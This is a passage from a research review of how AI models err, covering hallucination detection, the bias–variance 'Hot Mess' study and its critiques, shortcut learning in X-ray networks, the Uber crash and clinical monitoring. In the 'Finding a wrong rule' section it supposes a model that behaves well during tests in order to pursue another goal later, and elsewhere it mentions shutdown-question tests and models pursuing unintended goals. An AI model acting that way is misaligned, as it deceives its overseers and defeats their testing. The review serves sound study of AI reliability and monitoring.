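This differs from CoinRun, where the wall-runner's internal state seemed to contain little information about the coin. Internet text often includes a misconception along with its correction, so a language model may learn to represent both.

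Probes also need labelled answers from the right kind of question. After training on TruthfulQA alone, they averaged only 0.39–0.66 on three other question sets, depending on the model. On a fourth set they did worse than guessing, although probes trained on that set were almost perfect. Training on several sets raised the averages to 0.73–0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. Labels from one kind of question are therefore a poor guide to errors on another, which seriously limits the use of probes for detecting an unexpected shift.

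The comparison with semantic entropy also favours the probes because they judged answers supplied by the dataset, not answers the model had written. Cho and colleagues leave free-form answers to future work. Tan and colleagues did test probes on models' own answers, and found the drop on self-consistent errors shown in the table above.

Tan and colleagues improved the results by having a second language model process the first one's answer and training another probe on the second model's activations. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This rate can't be compared directly with the earlier finding that two models choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the multiple-choice questions they both get wrong, because here the second model could also be right or inconsistent.

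How much a second model helps depends on which model it is. On science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's own probe scored 0.825 for that model's answers. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model from the same series raised this only to 0.836, while adding Llama3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best combination did not use Qwen2.5-7B's activations. Much of the improvement may therefore come from using a larger model with more knowledge, which is not possible for the most capable model available.

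### Rewording the question

Repeated sampling can produce different answers, but the wording of the question stays the same. A consistent error might depend on that wording, in which case rephrasing the question could reveal it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest rewording as an extension of their method, similar to cross-examining a witness.

The earlier split of an ensemble's uncertainty into average entropy and disagreement also works for rewordings of a question. Suppose we ask for Australia's capital in five ways, and the model always answers "Sydney" to three wordings and always "Canberra" to the other two. Semantic entropy is zero for each wording, but the pooled answers have an entropy of 0.97 bits, all of which comes from disagreement between wordings. If the model always answers "Sydney" to all five, the disagreement is also zero.

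Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) used rewording to sort the errors of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They wrote up to 30 paraphrases of each short-answer factual question, without adding hints, and also varied the answer-format instructions and the sampling settings. In a second version of the test, one of the instructions told the model to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The table shows the breakdown of errors with ten variants of each question.

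| Result across all the variants | Without the "I don't know" instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong, never expresses uncertainty | 36% | 4% |
| Right at least once | 62% | 64% |
| Never right, but expresses uncertainty at least once | 2% | 32% |

Some variant corrected 62% of the errors, and 36% persisted under every variant. The 36% is an upper bound, because further variants might still produce a right answer. The 62% may be too high, because an error counts as curable after a single right answer, which could come by chance. A model that guessed at random among five plausible answers would be right at least once in ten independent attempts 89% of the time.

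Rewording is also a weaker remedy than one might infer from the 62%. Among the curable errors, a typical question got a right answer on only 17% of the 30 paraphrases with Gemma and 13% with Llama. A majority vote over the paraphrases would usually still be wrong. At a success rate of 13%, someone who tried three paraphrases would have a 34% chance of seeing at least one right answer.

The second column shows a much larger effect from a small change. When the instructions allowed "I don't know", the share of errors that were always confident fell from 36% to 4%. So for most of these errors, the model was not certain under all conditions. But a question moved to the last row if the model expressed uncertainty even once, so the 32% doesn't mean that the models usually declined to answer. It also doesn't show how often the instruction would make them decline questions they could have answered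 correctly.

Seven detection methods based on uncertainty missed an average of 50% of the few errors that the model still made confidently, compared with 36% of the curable errors, though results varied widely between methods. On errors that persisted after rewording, methods that use internal activations did better than methods based on what the model writes, which agrees with the TruthfulQA results.

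### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for an error that persists however the question is reworded, whereas Farquhar and colleagues use it for an arbitrary error. Kim and colleagues call an error that rewording can fix a "semantic illusion", after the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People often answer "two" even though they know that it was Noah's ark.

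The two meanings are not exact opposites, because Kim and colleagues require only that the answer is never right, not that it is always the same.

| Behaviour | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer to every wording | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| A different wrong answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Sometimes right and sometimes wrong | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
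| Always wrong for the original wording, but right for another | Not a confabulation | Semantic illusion |

Other recent work, such as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, still uses "confabulations" to mean arbitrary answers that contradict one another. A claim that a method "detects confabulations" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition is being used.

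The last row of the table fits least well into a simple split between wrong rules and random slips. The model makes the same error every time it is asked the question in the same words, so repeated sampling would miss it. But the wrong rule applies only to certain wordings, and the model can answer correctly under others.

### When the right answer is probable but loses

A model can also give the right answer a substantial probability and still get the question wrong. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could start an accepted version of the right answer. In nine models tuned to follow instructions, this total was at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of wrong outputs. The share rose with size in both model families, from 16% in the smallest models to 41% in Qwen2.5-72B and 47% in Llama-3.1-70B.

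These figures, which reach 47%, may overstate how often the right answer was available to the models, because in about 80% of these failures the wrong answer began with the same token as the right one. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", a high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that the model also gave "Smith" a high probability. The remaining failures, where the first token doesn't fit the right answer, are better evidence that the right answer was available, but they make up only 2.9% to 10.2% of all wrong outputs. This share also tended to rise with model size.

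In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. It could start with the tokens "Saint" (probability 0.244), "C" (0.131) or "St" (0.115), and these and other variants had a total probability of 0.501. The most probable single token was "Mos" (0.312), which starts a wrong answer, so greedy decoding picks it every time. Sampling at temperature 1 would start the right answer on about half of the attempts.

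The same model, asked the same question, therefore makes a consistent error under greedy decoding and a random one under another decoding rule. Calling the error ignorance would be misleading, since the right answer was the most probable one overall. But under greedy decoding it isn't a slip either, because trying again never helps. Dividing errors into ignorance and slips doesn't work well when the model has the right answer available but regularly gives a different one.

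Repeated sampling can detect many of these errors if the temperature is high enough. When tokens that fit the right answer have a total probability of at least 0.2, the chance that none of ten samples at temperature 1 starts with such a token is at most 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A low temperature makes these tokens less likely to appear, and greedy decoding never selects them.

Yeom and colleagues suggest adding up the probabilities of tokens with the same meaning before choosing, which would correct the cathedral example. It would help less with large models tuned to follow instructions. When these models are wrong, the right answer's probability is usually already concentrated on one token, and a wrong token is more probable. When Qwen2.5-72B started with a token that didn't fit the right answer, that token was on average 1.65 times as probable as all the right first tokens together. The average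 probability of the wrong token rose from 0.31 in the smallest tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.3 in models without this tuning. The tuning that concentrates larger models' probability on one token when they are right seems to do the same when they are wrong.

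## Splitting language models' errors into bias and variance

Semantic entropy needs no answer key, so it measures how much a model's answers vary but not how far they are from the truth. With an answer key, researchers can use the same kind of repeated samples to split a model's error into bias and variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study how highly capable AI systems are likely to fail. A system might consistently pursue a goal nobody intended, which would appear as bias, or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no stable goal, which would appear as variance.

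### One model, many attempts

The textbook calculation averages over training runs. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and averaged over repeated attempts at the same task. The attempts differed in the random sampling of the output and, in some tests, in the worked examples placed before the question. This procedure does not show what another training run would have produced, so a model's wrong rule counts as bias even if few training seeds lead to it.

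Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = (sum of variances over all questions) / (sum of errors over all questions).

For squared error on a four-option question, each answer becomes a list of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Suppose the right answer is A, and in ten samples the model answers B nine times and A once. The average answer is (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0) and the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0), so

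bias² = (1 − 0.1)² + (0 − 0.9)² = 1.62.

The variance is the average squared distance between the ten answers and their own average. This distance is 0.02 for each B and 1.62 for the A, which gives

variance = (9 × 0.02 + 1.62) / 10 = 0.18.

The total error is 1.80, and the error-incoherence is 0.18 / 1.80 = 0.10.

| Answers when A is right | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
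| Always B | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B nine times in ten, A once | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| All four options equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| A nine times in ten, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The model that is usually wrong and the one that is usually right both have a variance of 0.18, so their error-incoherence differs because their bias differs. If a model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the squared bias is 2(1 − p)² and the variance is 2p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is p. On such a question, error-incoherence rises as the model becomes more accurate.

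Varying the worked examples also affects the result. Suppose a model always gives the correct answer, A, with seven sets of examples and always gives a wrong answer, B, with three others. Pooling the answers gives an error-incoherence of 0.7. But someone who uses one of those three sets will get B every time. For that person the error is entirely systematic, as with the questions in the previous section that a model got wrong only under certain wordings.

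### The tests

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times. Much stronger models have appeared since.

| Test | Task | What varies between attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | Sampling, and ten different sets of worked examples |
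| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing 500 reported problems in real software, scored by the unit tests that pass | Sampling |
| Model-written safety questions | Questions about matters such as being shut down, with a labelled safe answer | Sampling |
| Synthetic optimizer | Small networks imitating a step-by-step search for the lowest point of a mathematical function | Starting point |

On GPQA and MMLU, the commercial models gave a probability for each option, so they could express doubt without picking an answer at random. The main results for multiple-choice questions use the log score, but squared error gave similar trends.

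To check how sample size affected the results, the researchers drew 100 answers per question from o3-mini on GPQA and recalculated bias and variance with smaller samples. The overall figures stabilized at around 30 samples, but those for a single question may need more. This matters for finding a particular wrong rule rather than only comparing averages.

### Longer reasoning and more variable errors

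The most consistent finding is that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, meaning the intermediate steps it writes out before answering. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by the average length of these steps and found this rise in all the commercial models. Error-incoherence also rose with the number of actions a model took on SWE-bench. The Qwen3 models followed nearly the same line whatever their size.

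Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts for each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. Error-incoherence was also higher in SWE-bench attempts with more actions.

This is stronger evidence than the comparison between questions, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the variation. On many questions, a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support several. Attempts with long reasoning would then spread over more answers because of the question, whichever model was answering. Asking the models to reason longer, by raising the limit in their settings, instead improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model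 except Sonnet 4.

### Larger models

The effect of model size is less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On the easy questions, their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions also rose slightly for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3.

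The synthetic experiment gave a clearer trend. Networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters repeatedly predicted the next step towards the lowest point of the function. Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

However, "variance" has a different meaning in this experiment. The networks always chose their most probable output, so a network run twice from the same starting point would follow the same path. The variance must therefore come from differences among the 4,096 starting points. An error that appears every time from one starting point is systematic for that input, even if errors from other starting points go in other directions. The experiment shows that the larger networks' errors had no common direction, but not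 that they were random.

A third line of evidence is a small survey that Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, published in 2023. Some participants ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Only 11 people did the ranking, and their answers are evidence of how people use the two words more than of how AI systems fail.

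### Averaging removes the variance

Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's probabilities over several attempts at each GPQA question before scoring them. Averaging E attempts, for E up to 32, divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts.

For the model that answers B nine times in ten, averaging ten attempts lowers the variance from 0.18 to 0.018. The squared bias stays at 1.62, so the total error falls only from 1.80 to 1.64. For the model that guesses among all four options, the total error falls from 1.50 to 0.83. Error-incoherence falls sharply, to 0.01 and 0.09 respectively, because averaging removes the inconsistent part of the error and leaves the systematic part. Lower error-incoherence therefore doesn't mean a model has become safer or more accurate. Hägele and colleagues also note that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world,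 because the agent can't undo an action and try again.

### A proportion without a size

Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't depend on how large the error is. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted online soon after the paper, gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but the critic sees no reason to conclude that the model won't pursue goals that conflict with its users' interests. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by this definition.

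Sohl-Dickstein accepts the point about the broken model but thinks we would be much better off with the low-bias model. If that model pursued an unintended goal, the goal would probably differ between runs and change over time. Sohl-Dickstein makes an exception for a model trained directly towards a bad goal. Sohl-Dickstein also argues that the research concerns the mix of bias and variance in errors, not the number of errors. AI companies work hard to reduce the number but don't deliberately change the mix.

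The reply is reasonable for errors spread over many questions, but average squared bias can also be tiny when a model makes a completely consistent error on rare inputs. If a model always chooses the same wrong answer to one question in a million, that error adds only 0.000002 to the average.

The same problem of scale affects comparisons between models. Suppose a small model gives the right answer four times in ten and the same wrong answer six times, while a larger model is right nine times in ten. The larger model is more consistent by an ordinary measure, because its variance is 0.18 rather than 0.48, but its error-incoherence is higher, at 0.9 rather than 0.4.

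With the log score, the effect can be more extreme. If a model answers with a single letter, the other options have a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Hägele and colleagues therefore replace zeros with 10⁻¹². With six right answers and four identical wrong ones, the rescaled geometric mean then gives the right option a probability of 0.996. The bias almost disappears, and error-incoherence is above 0.999. Error-incoherence would also be above 0.999 with 99 right answers in 100.

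This may help explain a disagreement about the data. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the raw results and found that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend to error-incoherence. Both results can be correct, because a model's answers can become more consistent while variance makes up a growing share of its remaining error.

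### Inability, wrong goals and the word "incoherence"

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* also objects to treating bias as a sign of a wrong goal. The smallest networks in the synthetic experiment had a large bias because they could not follow the path to the lowest point, not because they were heading for a different point. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction unclear, since a lack of ability can also make a model tend to behave in a certain way.

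A consistent error can come from an inability or from a wrong goal, and the difference affects what to expect from a stronger model. More capability should correct an inability, but it could make a model pursue a wrong goal more effectively. A measure based only on outcomes doesn't distinguish the two. For example, an agent that gets stuck in the same place every time makes a consistent error, but it doesn't necessarily have a wrong goal.

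The critic's complaint about the word "incoherence" had more effect. The word usually suggests confused reasoning or failure to stick to a plan, but a model can reason clearly on every attempt and still reach different answers. One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence", though the conference abstract still uses "incoherence". Hägele and colleagues also revised their blog post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for parts of the original post, which the team had written in a hurry.

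The critic and Sohl-Dickstein still disagree about how to weigh the results on size. The critic points out that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replies that error-incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of the three settings, but these two are the synthetic networks and the survey. The tests on language models are mixed, so the finding about length has much better support than the one about size.

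The disagreement extends to why variance should persist in advanced systems. Hägele and colleagues argue that language models are not naturally optimizers, meaning systems that steer towards a fixed objective, and that very few possible systems are. According to the critique, very few possible systems write grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do. Sohl-Dickstein agrees that every useful property takes work to produce. It is still unclear whether training makes a model an effective optimizer before giving it the right objective.

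Variance can also have several causes. One critic thinks the measure mixes three kinds of failure. An agent may lose track of an instruction from much earlier, fail to look up information it needs, or have all the relevant information and still make a harmful choice because its values are wrong. The critic proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision, then giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more information. Errors that remain after both changes would point to wrong values. This test would reveal more about the cause than taking more samples, but it is only a proposal so far.

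### Goals that training gets wrong

Hägele and colleagues add an important caveat by splitting the bias itself:

bias = (average behaviour − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective).

They believe the second part was negligible in their tests, where the target was a correct answer or working code. They expect it to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing, because a more capable model will pursue the mistaken objective more accurately and consistently. They therefore conclude that research on badly chosen training goals becomes relatively more important, but they do not conclude that systematic failures will disappear.

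The wall-runner in CoinRun doesn't fit that description. Its reward came only from the coin, so the training objective was correct. Its error belongs to the first part of the bias, which Hägele and colleagues expect to shrink as models get better at their training objective. But that error was already close to zero on the training levels, so better training there would make the agent more reliable but wouldn't train it to follow the coin elsewhere.

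### Evidence from later models

No full replication on newer models seems to have appeared, but several 2026 studies test some of the original findings. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 SWE-bench tasks. On most tasks, a model's five runs either all succeeded or all failed.

Mehta counted tasks where a model submitted a fix every time and every fix failed. These tasks accounted for 80% of failed runs for Llama 4 and 68% for GPT-5, but 40% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 16% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If success on the whole task counts as 1 and failure as 0, these tasks have no variance, so error-incoherence can be at most 0.20 for Llama 4 and 0.32 for GPT-5.

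This suggests that systematic errors dominate for those two models, but the figures don't directly contradict Hägele and colleagues, who scored individual unit tests. Mehta also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which reduces variation, and five failures in a row can happen by chance. Failed fixes for the same task resembled one another more than fixes for unrelated tasks did, which Mehta takes as a sign that the model repeats one misreading. But any two attempts to repair the same fault are likely to have something in common. Mehta also found that consistent failures tended to occur in shorter runs, which fits the earlier finding about length, but the correlation was weak (−0.26) and differences between the four models may explain part of it.

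Results on multiple-choice questions are similar. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, sampled 20 answers per question on harder versions of MMLU and GPQA and examined the questions where the majority answer was wrong. The wrong answers to a question were often all the same option, and they were more concentrated on one option in larger models and in reasoning models. However, selecting questions with a wrong majority favours consistent errors. The measure of concentration also ignores right answers, so eleven identical wrong answers and nine right ones count as fully concentrated, although their error-incoherence would be 0.45.

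Shen and Yao also compared a model's immediate answer with its answer after reasoning. When Qwen3-8B's immediate answer was wrong, it gave the same wrong answer after reasoning in 26% of cases on the harder MMLU questions and in 62% on a set of story-based puzzles. A much larger Qwen model had similar rates, 32% and 59%. Longer reasoning can therefore preserve an error as well as add variation.

Improvements in reliability are also uneven. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found only small gains over 24 months of model development. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models succeeded more often in repeated attempts at tasks within their reach, on every benchmark tested except one about health. Neither result shows how the remaining errors divide into bias and variance.

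Graham and colleagues question whether variation in a model's answers shows incoherence. A model may give different answers because the question is ambiguous or because it has no preference. For example, Hägele and colleagues report that Sonnet 4 kept switching between two options when asked about being disconnected. This may reveal an unstable goal, or the model may have had no settled view and had to choose something.

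To reduce these problems, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that were either high-stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. They sampled each model 20 times per question and had another language model group answers that one person could sincerely hold at the same time. Answers from Anthropic and OpenAI models fell into an average of about 1.06 groups per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions. The researchers don't take this as proof of coherence, because they designed the test to detect only glaring contradictions.

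Models fine-tuned on narrow, harmful data did much worse. After training on insecure code, a version of GPT-4.1 gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked who it was. Another model, trained on facts matching Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when users asked who they were as when they asked who it was. These models had learned something bad from their training, but it appeared as contradictory behaviour instead of one stable goal. High variance therefore doesn't show that an error has a random cause. Two of the most inconsistent models also lost 16 and 20 percentage points on a school mathematics test, so general damage from the fine-tuning may explain some of the contradictions.

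### Finding a wrong rule in the errors

Error-incoherence can reveal that a model makes the same mistake repeatedly, but only on questions that trigger the mistake and have a known right answer. Suppose a wall-runner gets the coin in 95% of attempts on every ordinary CoinRun level, but never gets it on levels where the coin has been moved. The table shows its error-incoherence on different sets of levels.

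| Share of levels with a moved coin | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.05 |

The agent is the same in every row. On ordinary levels, its few errors are random slips, so someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that it had no wrong goal. With 1% of the levels changed, the agent fails every changed level, but its errors still look mostly random on average. A model that behaves well during tests in order to pursue another goal later would cause the same problem. Sohl-Dickstein argues that such a model's failures would count as bias, but this holds only for failures the test captures.

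The results for individual questions are more useful than the total. If a model gives the same wrong answer to many questions that share a feature, it may be following a wrong rule, as the BERT models did on sentences with overlapping words. A single consistent error is weaker evidence, because the model may lack one fact or the answer key may be wrong. Hägele and colleagues assume the key is always right, but an error in it would make a consistently correct model look biased.

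Even 30 identical errors on one question leave some doubt about whether the model always gets it wrong, since a model with a 10% chance of answering correctly would fail 30 times in a row about 4% of the time. Testing more questions that share a feature suspected of causing the error would help more than sampling the same question again, but only if someone already suspects such a feature.

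## Evidence from systems in use

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments in which researchers chose the shift and knew the right answers, and much less comes from systems in use. Plaut's research agenda cites two cases as real-world examples of harmful misgeneralization: networks that detect pneumonia in X-rays, and a fatal crash of a self-driving test car. Only the crash involved a system in use. The X-ray networks never diagnosed a patient, but the researchers who studied them traced their wrong rule in unusual detail.

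### X-ray networks that recognized the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 stored chest X-rays from three US sources: Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and a group of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The table shows each neural network's AUROC for detecting pneumonia.

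| Source of training X-rays | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the combined X-rays, but that figure is misleading because it mixes skill at finding pneumonia with skill at recognizing Mount Sinai. It makes the network seem to get much worse in Indiana, where it scored 0.815. Ranking the combined X-rays by hospital alone, without looking at the lungs, already gives 0.861. On each hospital's X-rays separately, where recognizing the hospital doesn't help, the same network scored only 0.805 and 0.733.

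A network trained to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for over 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One strong cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Removing the token would not have been enough to hide the hospital, because the network could usually identify NIH X-rays with at least 95% certainty from most small regions of the image.

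Similar cues existed within Mount Sinai. A network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so a detector could use the scanner as a shortcut even if it was used only at Mount Sinai.

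Zech and colleagues tested whether networks exploit such differences by building training sets in which only the share of pneumonia cases at each hospital varied. When the share was 5% at both hospitals, AUROC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, AUROC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 on the Indiana X-rays. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. Differences in labelling may also explain part of the original gap between hospitals, since the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays was more liberal in counting possible cases as pneumonia.

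Zech and colleagues did not measure disagreement between networks, but doing so might not have exposed the shortcut. Recognizing the hospital raised the training score, so training would have pushed networks with different seeds toward the same shortcut. A monitor that measures distance from the training images might have been better at detecting the move to Indiana, because those X-rays were easy to tell apart from the others. But it would have raised the same alarm for a network that used only the lungs, and it probably would not have raised one at Mount Sinai, where the shortcut still worked.

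Scoring each hospital separately gave the most informative signal. It reveals the gap between 0.931 and the two lower figures, and it requires only labels and a record of where each image came from, with no X-rays from a third hospital.

### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software calculated in the last seconds. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

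| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement | In the car's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No |
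| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | No |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane | Yes |

Two design choices made these changes dangerous. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the pedestrian was steadily crossing the road. It also predicted movement partly from the typical goal of each kind of object. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane, and it treated an unknown object, which had no goal, as stationary. Pedestrians had an explicit goal only if they were near a crosswalk. The software might still have predicted the crossing from her speed and direction, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. The NTSB concludes that the design did not account for jaywalking.

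Uber's engineers built this assumption into the system, and the report does not describe it as learned by a network. But it had the same effect as a learned wrong rule, because it applied whenever someone crossed the street outside a crosswalk.

The changing classifications did provide a signal of spread. If the software had slowed the car when the classification changed repeatedly, it might have prevented the crash. Under its own braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.7 mph. By 2.7 seconds before impact, the classification had already changed several times, and the car still had more than 50 metres left.

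But although the classifications changed, every prediction until 2.5 seconds before impact put her outside the car's path. A monitor that compared only this conclusion, the one that mattered for braking, would have found complete agreement. The changing labels would have indicated doubt about what the object was, not the missing assumption about where people cross. If the software had consistently misclassified her as a vehicle, there would have been no changes to detect.

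Uber also worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, so when the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. In this crash, that second ran from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB gives the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

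The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber's software switched off because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are optimistic. They still suggest that a second system with a different design can be more useful than another copy with the same assumptions.

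Uber could have discovered the assumption about crosswalks without an uncertainty estimate. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. Uber also trained its operators on a closed course with motorized dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and it could have used the same dummies to test whether the software predicted their paths. Uber later added crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal and made the software keep an object's earlier positions. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber had changed several parts at once, so the simulation doesn't show how much the new goal contributed.

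### Monitoring in hospitals

Radiology accounts for about three-quarters of the AI-enabled medical devices authorized in the United States, but Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) write in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that most systems in use lack robust performance monitoring. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe and found that the most common method was manually comparing the AI's past results with radiologists' reports. Most of the radiologists' projects had not yet reached full clinical use.

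*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 of its own imaging algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff track how often each algorithm runs, whether it crashes, and whether patients or scanner settings differ from those seen before. Users report errors, and for three of the algorithms, specialists correct the outlines the AI draws, which shows where it went wrong.

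The weekly counts revealed that two algorithms had stopped receiving scans, one because somebody had changed the description attached to the images. The monitoring that Cook and colleagues describe relies on such records and on human feedback, not on disagreement between models. A count of runs won't reveal a wrong rule, because an algorithm that uses a shortcut still runs normally. The specialists' corrections could reveal one, since they supply the right answers for cases from actual practice.

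*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) is the best available source of figures on a disagreement monitor. The researchers monitored a commercial product that detects bleeding in brain scans and is cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. They could not see inside it, so they trained five networks of different designs for the same task and counted how many agreed with its answer. They designed the monitor for live use but tested it on 2,919 stored scans, 45% of which showed a bleed.

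| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one network disagrees | 848 | 454 |

If any disagreement counts as an alarm, the monitor catches 77% of the product's 592 errors but also flags 36% of its correct answers. About 35% of the alarms flag actual errors. All five networks agreed with the product on the other 138 errors, and the study's totals imply that 117 of these were missed bleeds. The product and all five networks would therefore have agreed on "no bleed" for about 9% of all patients who had one.

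Many of these shared errors involved very small bleeds or features that look like blood, such as calcium deposits and tumours. The counts don't show whether the networks had learned the same wrong rule or whether the scans were hard to read. The networks agreed on the errors despite their five different designs. Fang and colleagues warn that such agreement could give doctors false confidence.

They also tested a stricter rule to reduce false alarms. It flagged a "no bleed" answer only if all five networks disagreed with it, and a "bleed" answer if at least three did. They assumed that radiologists would correct every flagged error. When 5% of patients had a bleed, reviewing the flagged "bleed" answers raised accuracy on such answers by 38% relative to the product alone, with false alarms in 0.14% of cases. For "no bleed" answers, the gain was only 0.41%, with false alarms in 1.4% of cases.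 About 98% of the product's "no bleed" answers were already right in this setting, so there was little to correct.

This is useful evidence about errors in general, but it does not show what radiologists would do with the alarms in a busy hospital. Comparable figures for driving and language-model services are harder to get from the evidence covered so far. One crash cannot give a false-alarm rate, and the tests of semantic entropy used prepared questions with known answers, so they do not show how many false alarms a chatbot's users would face.

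### Few true alarms among many

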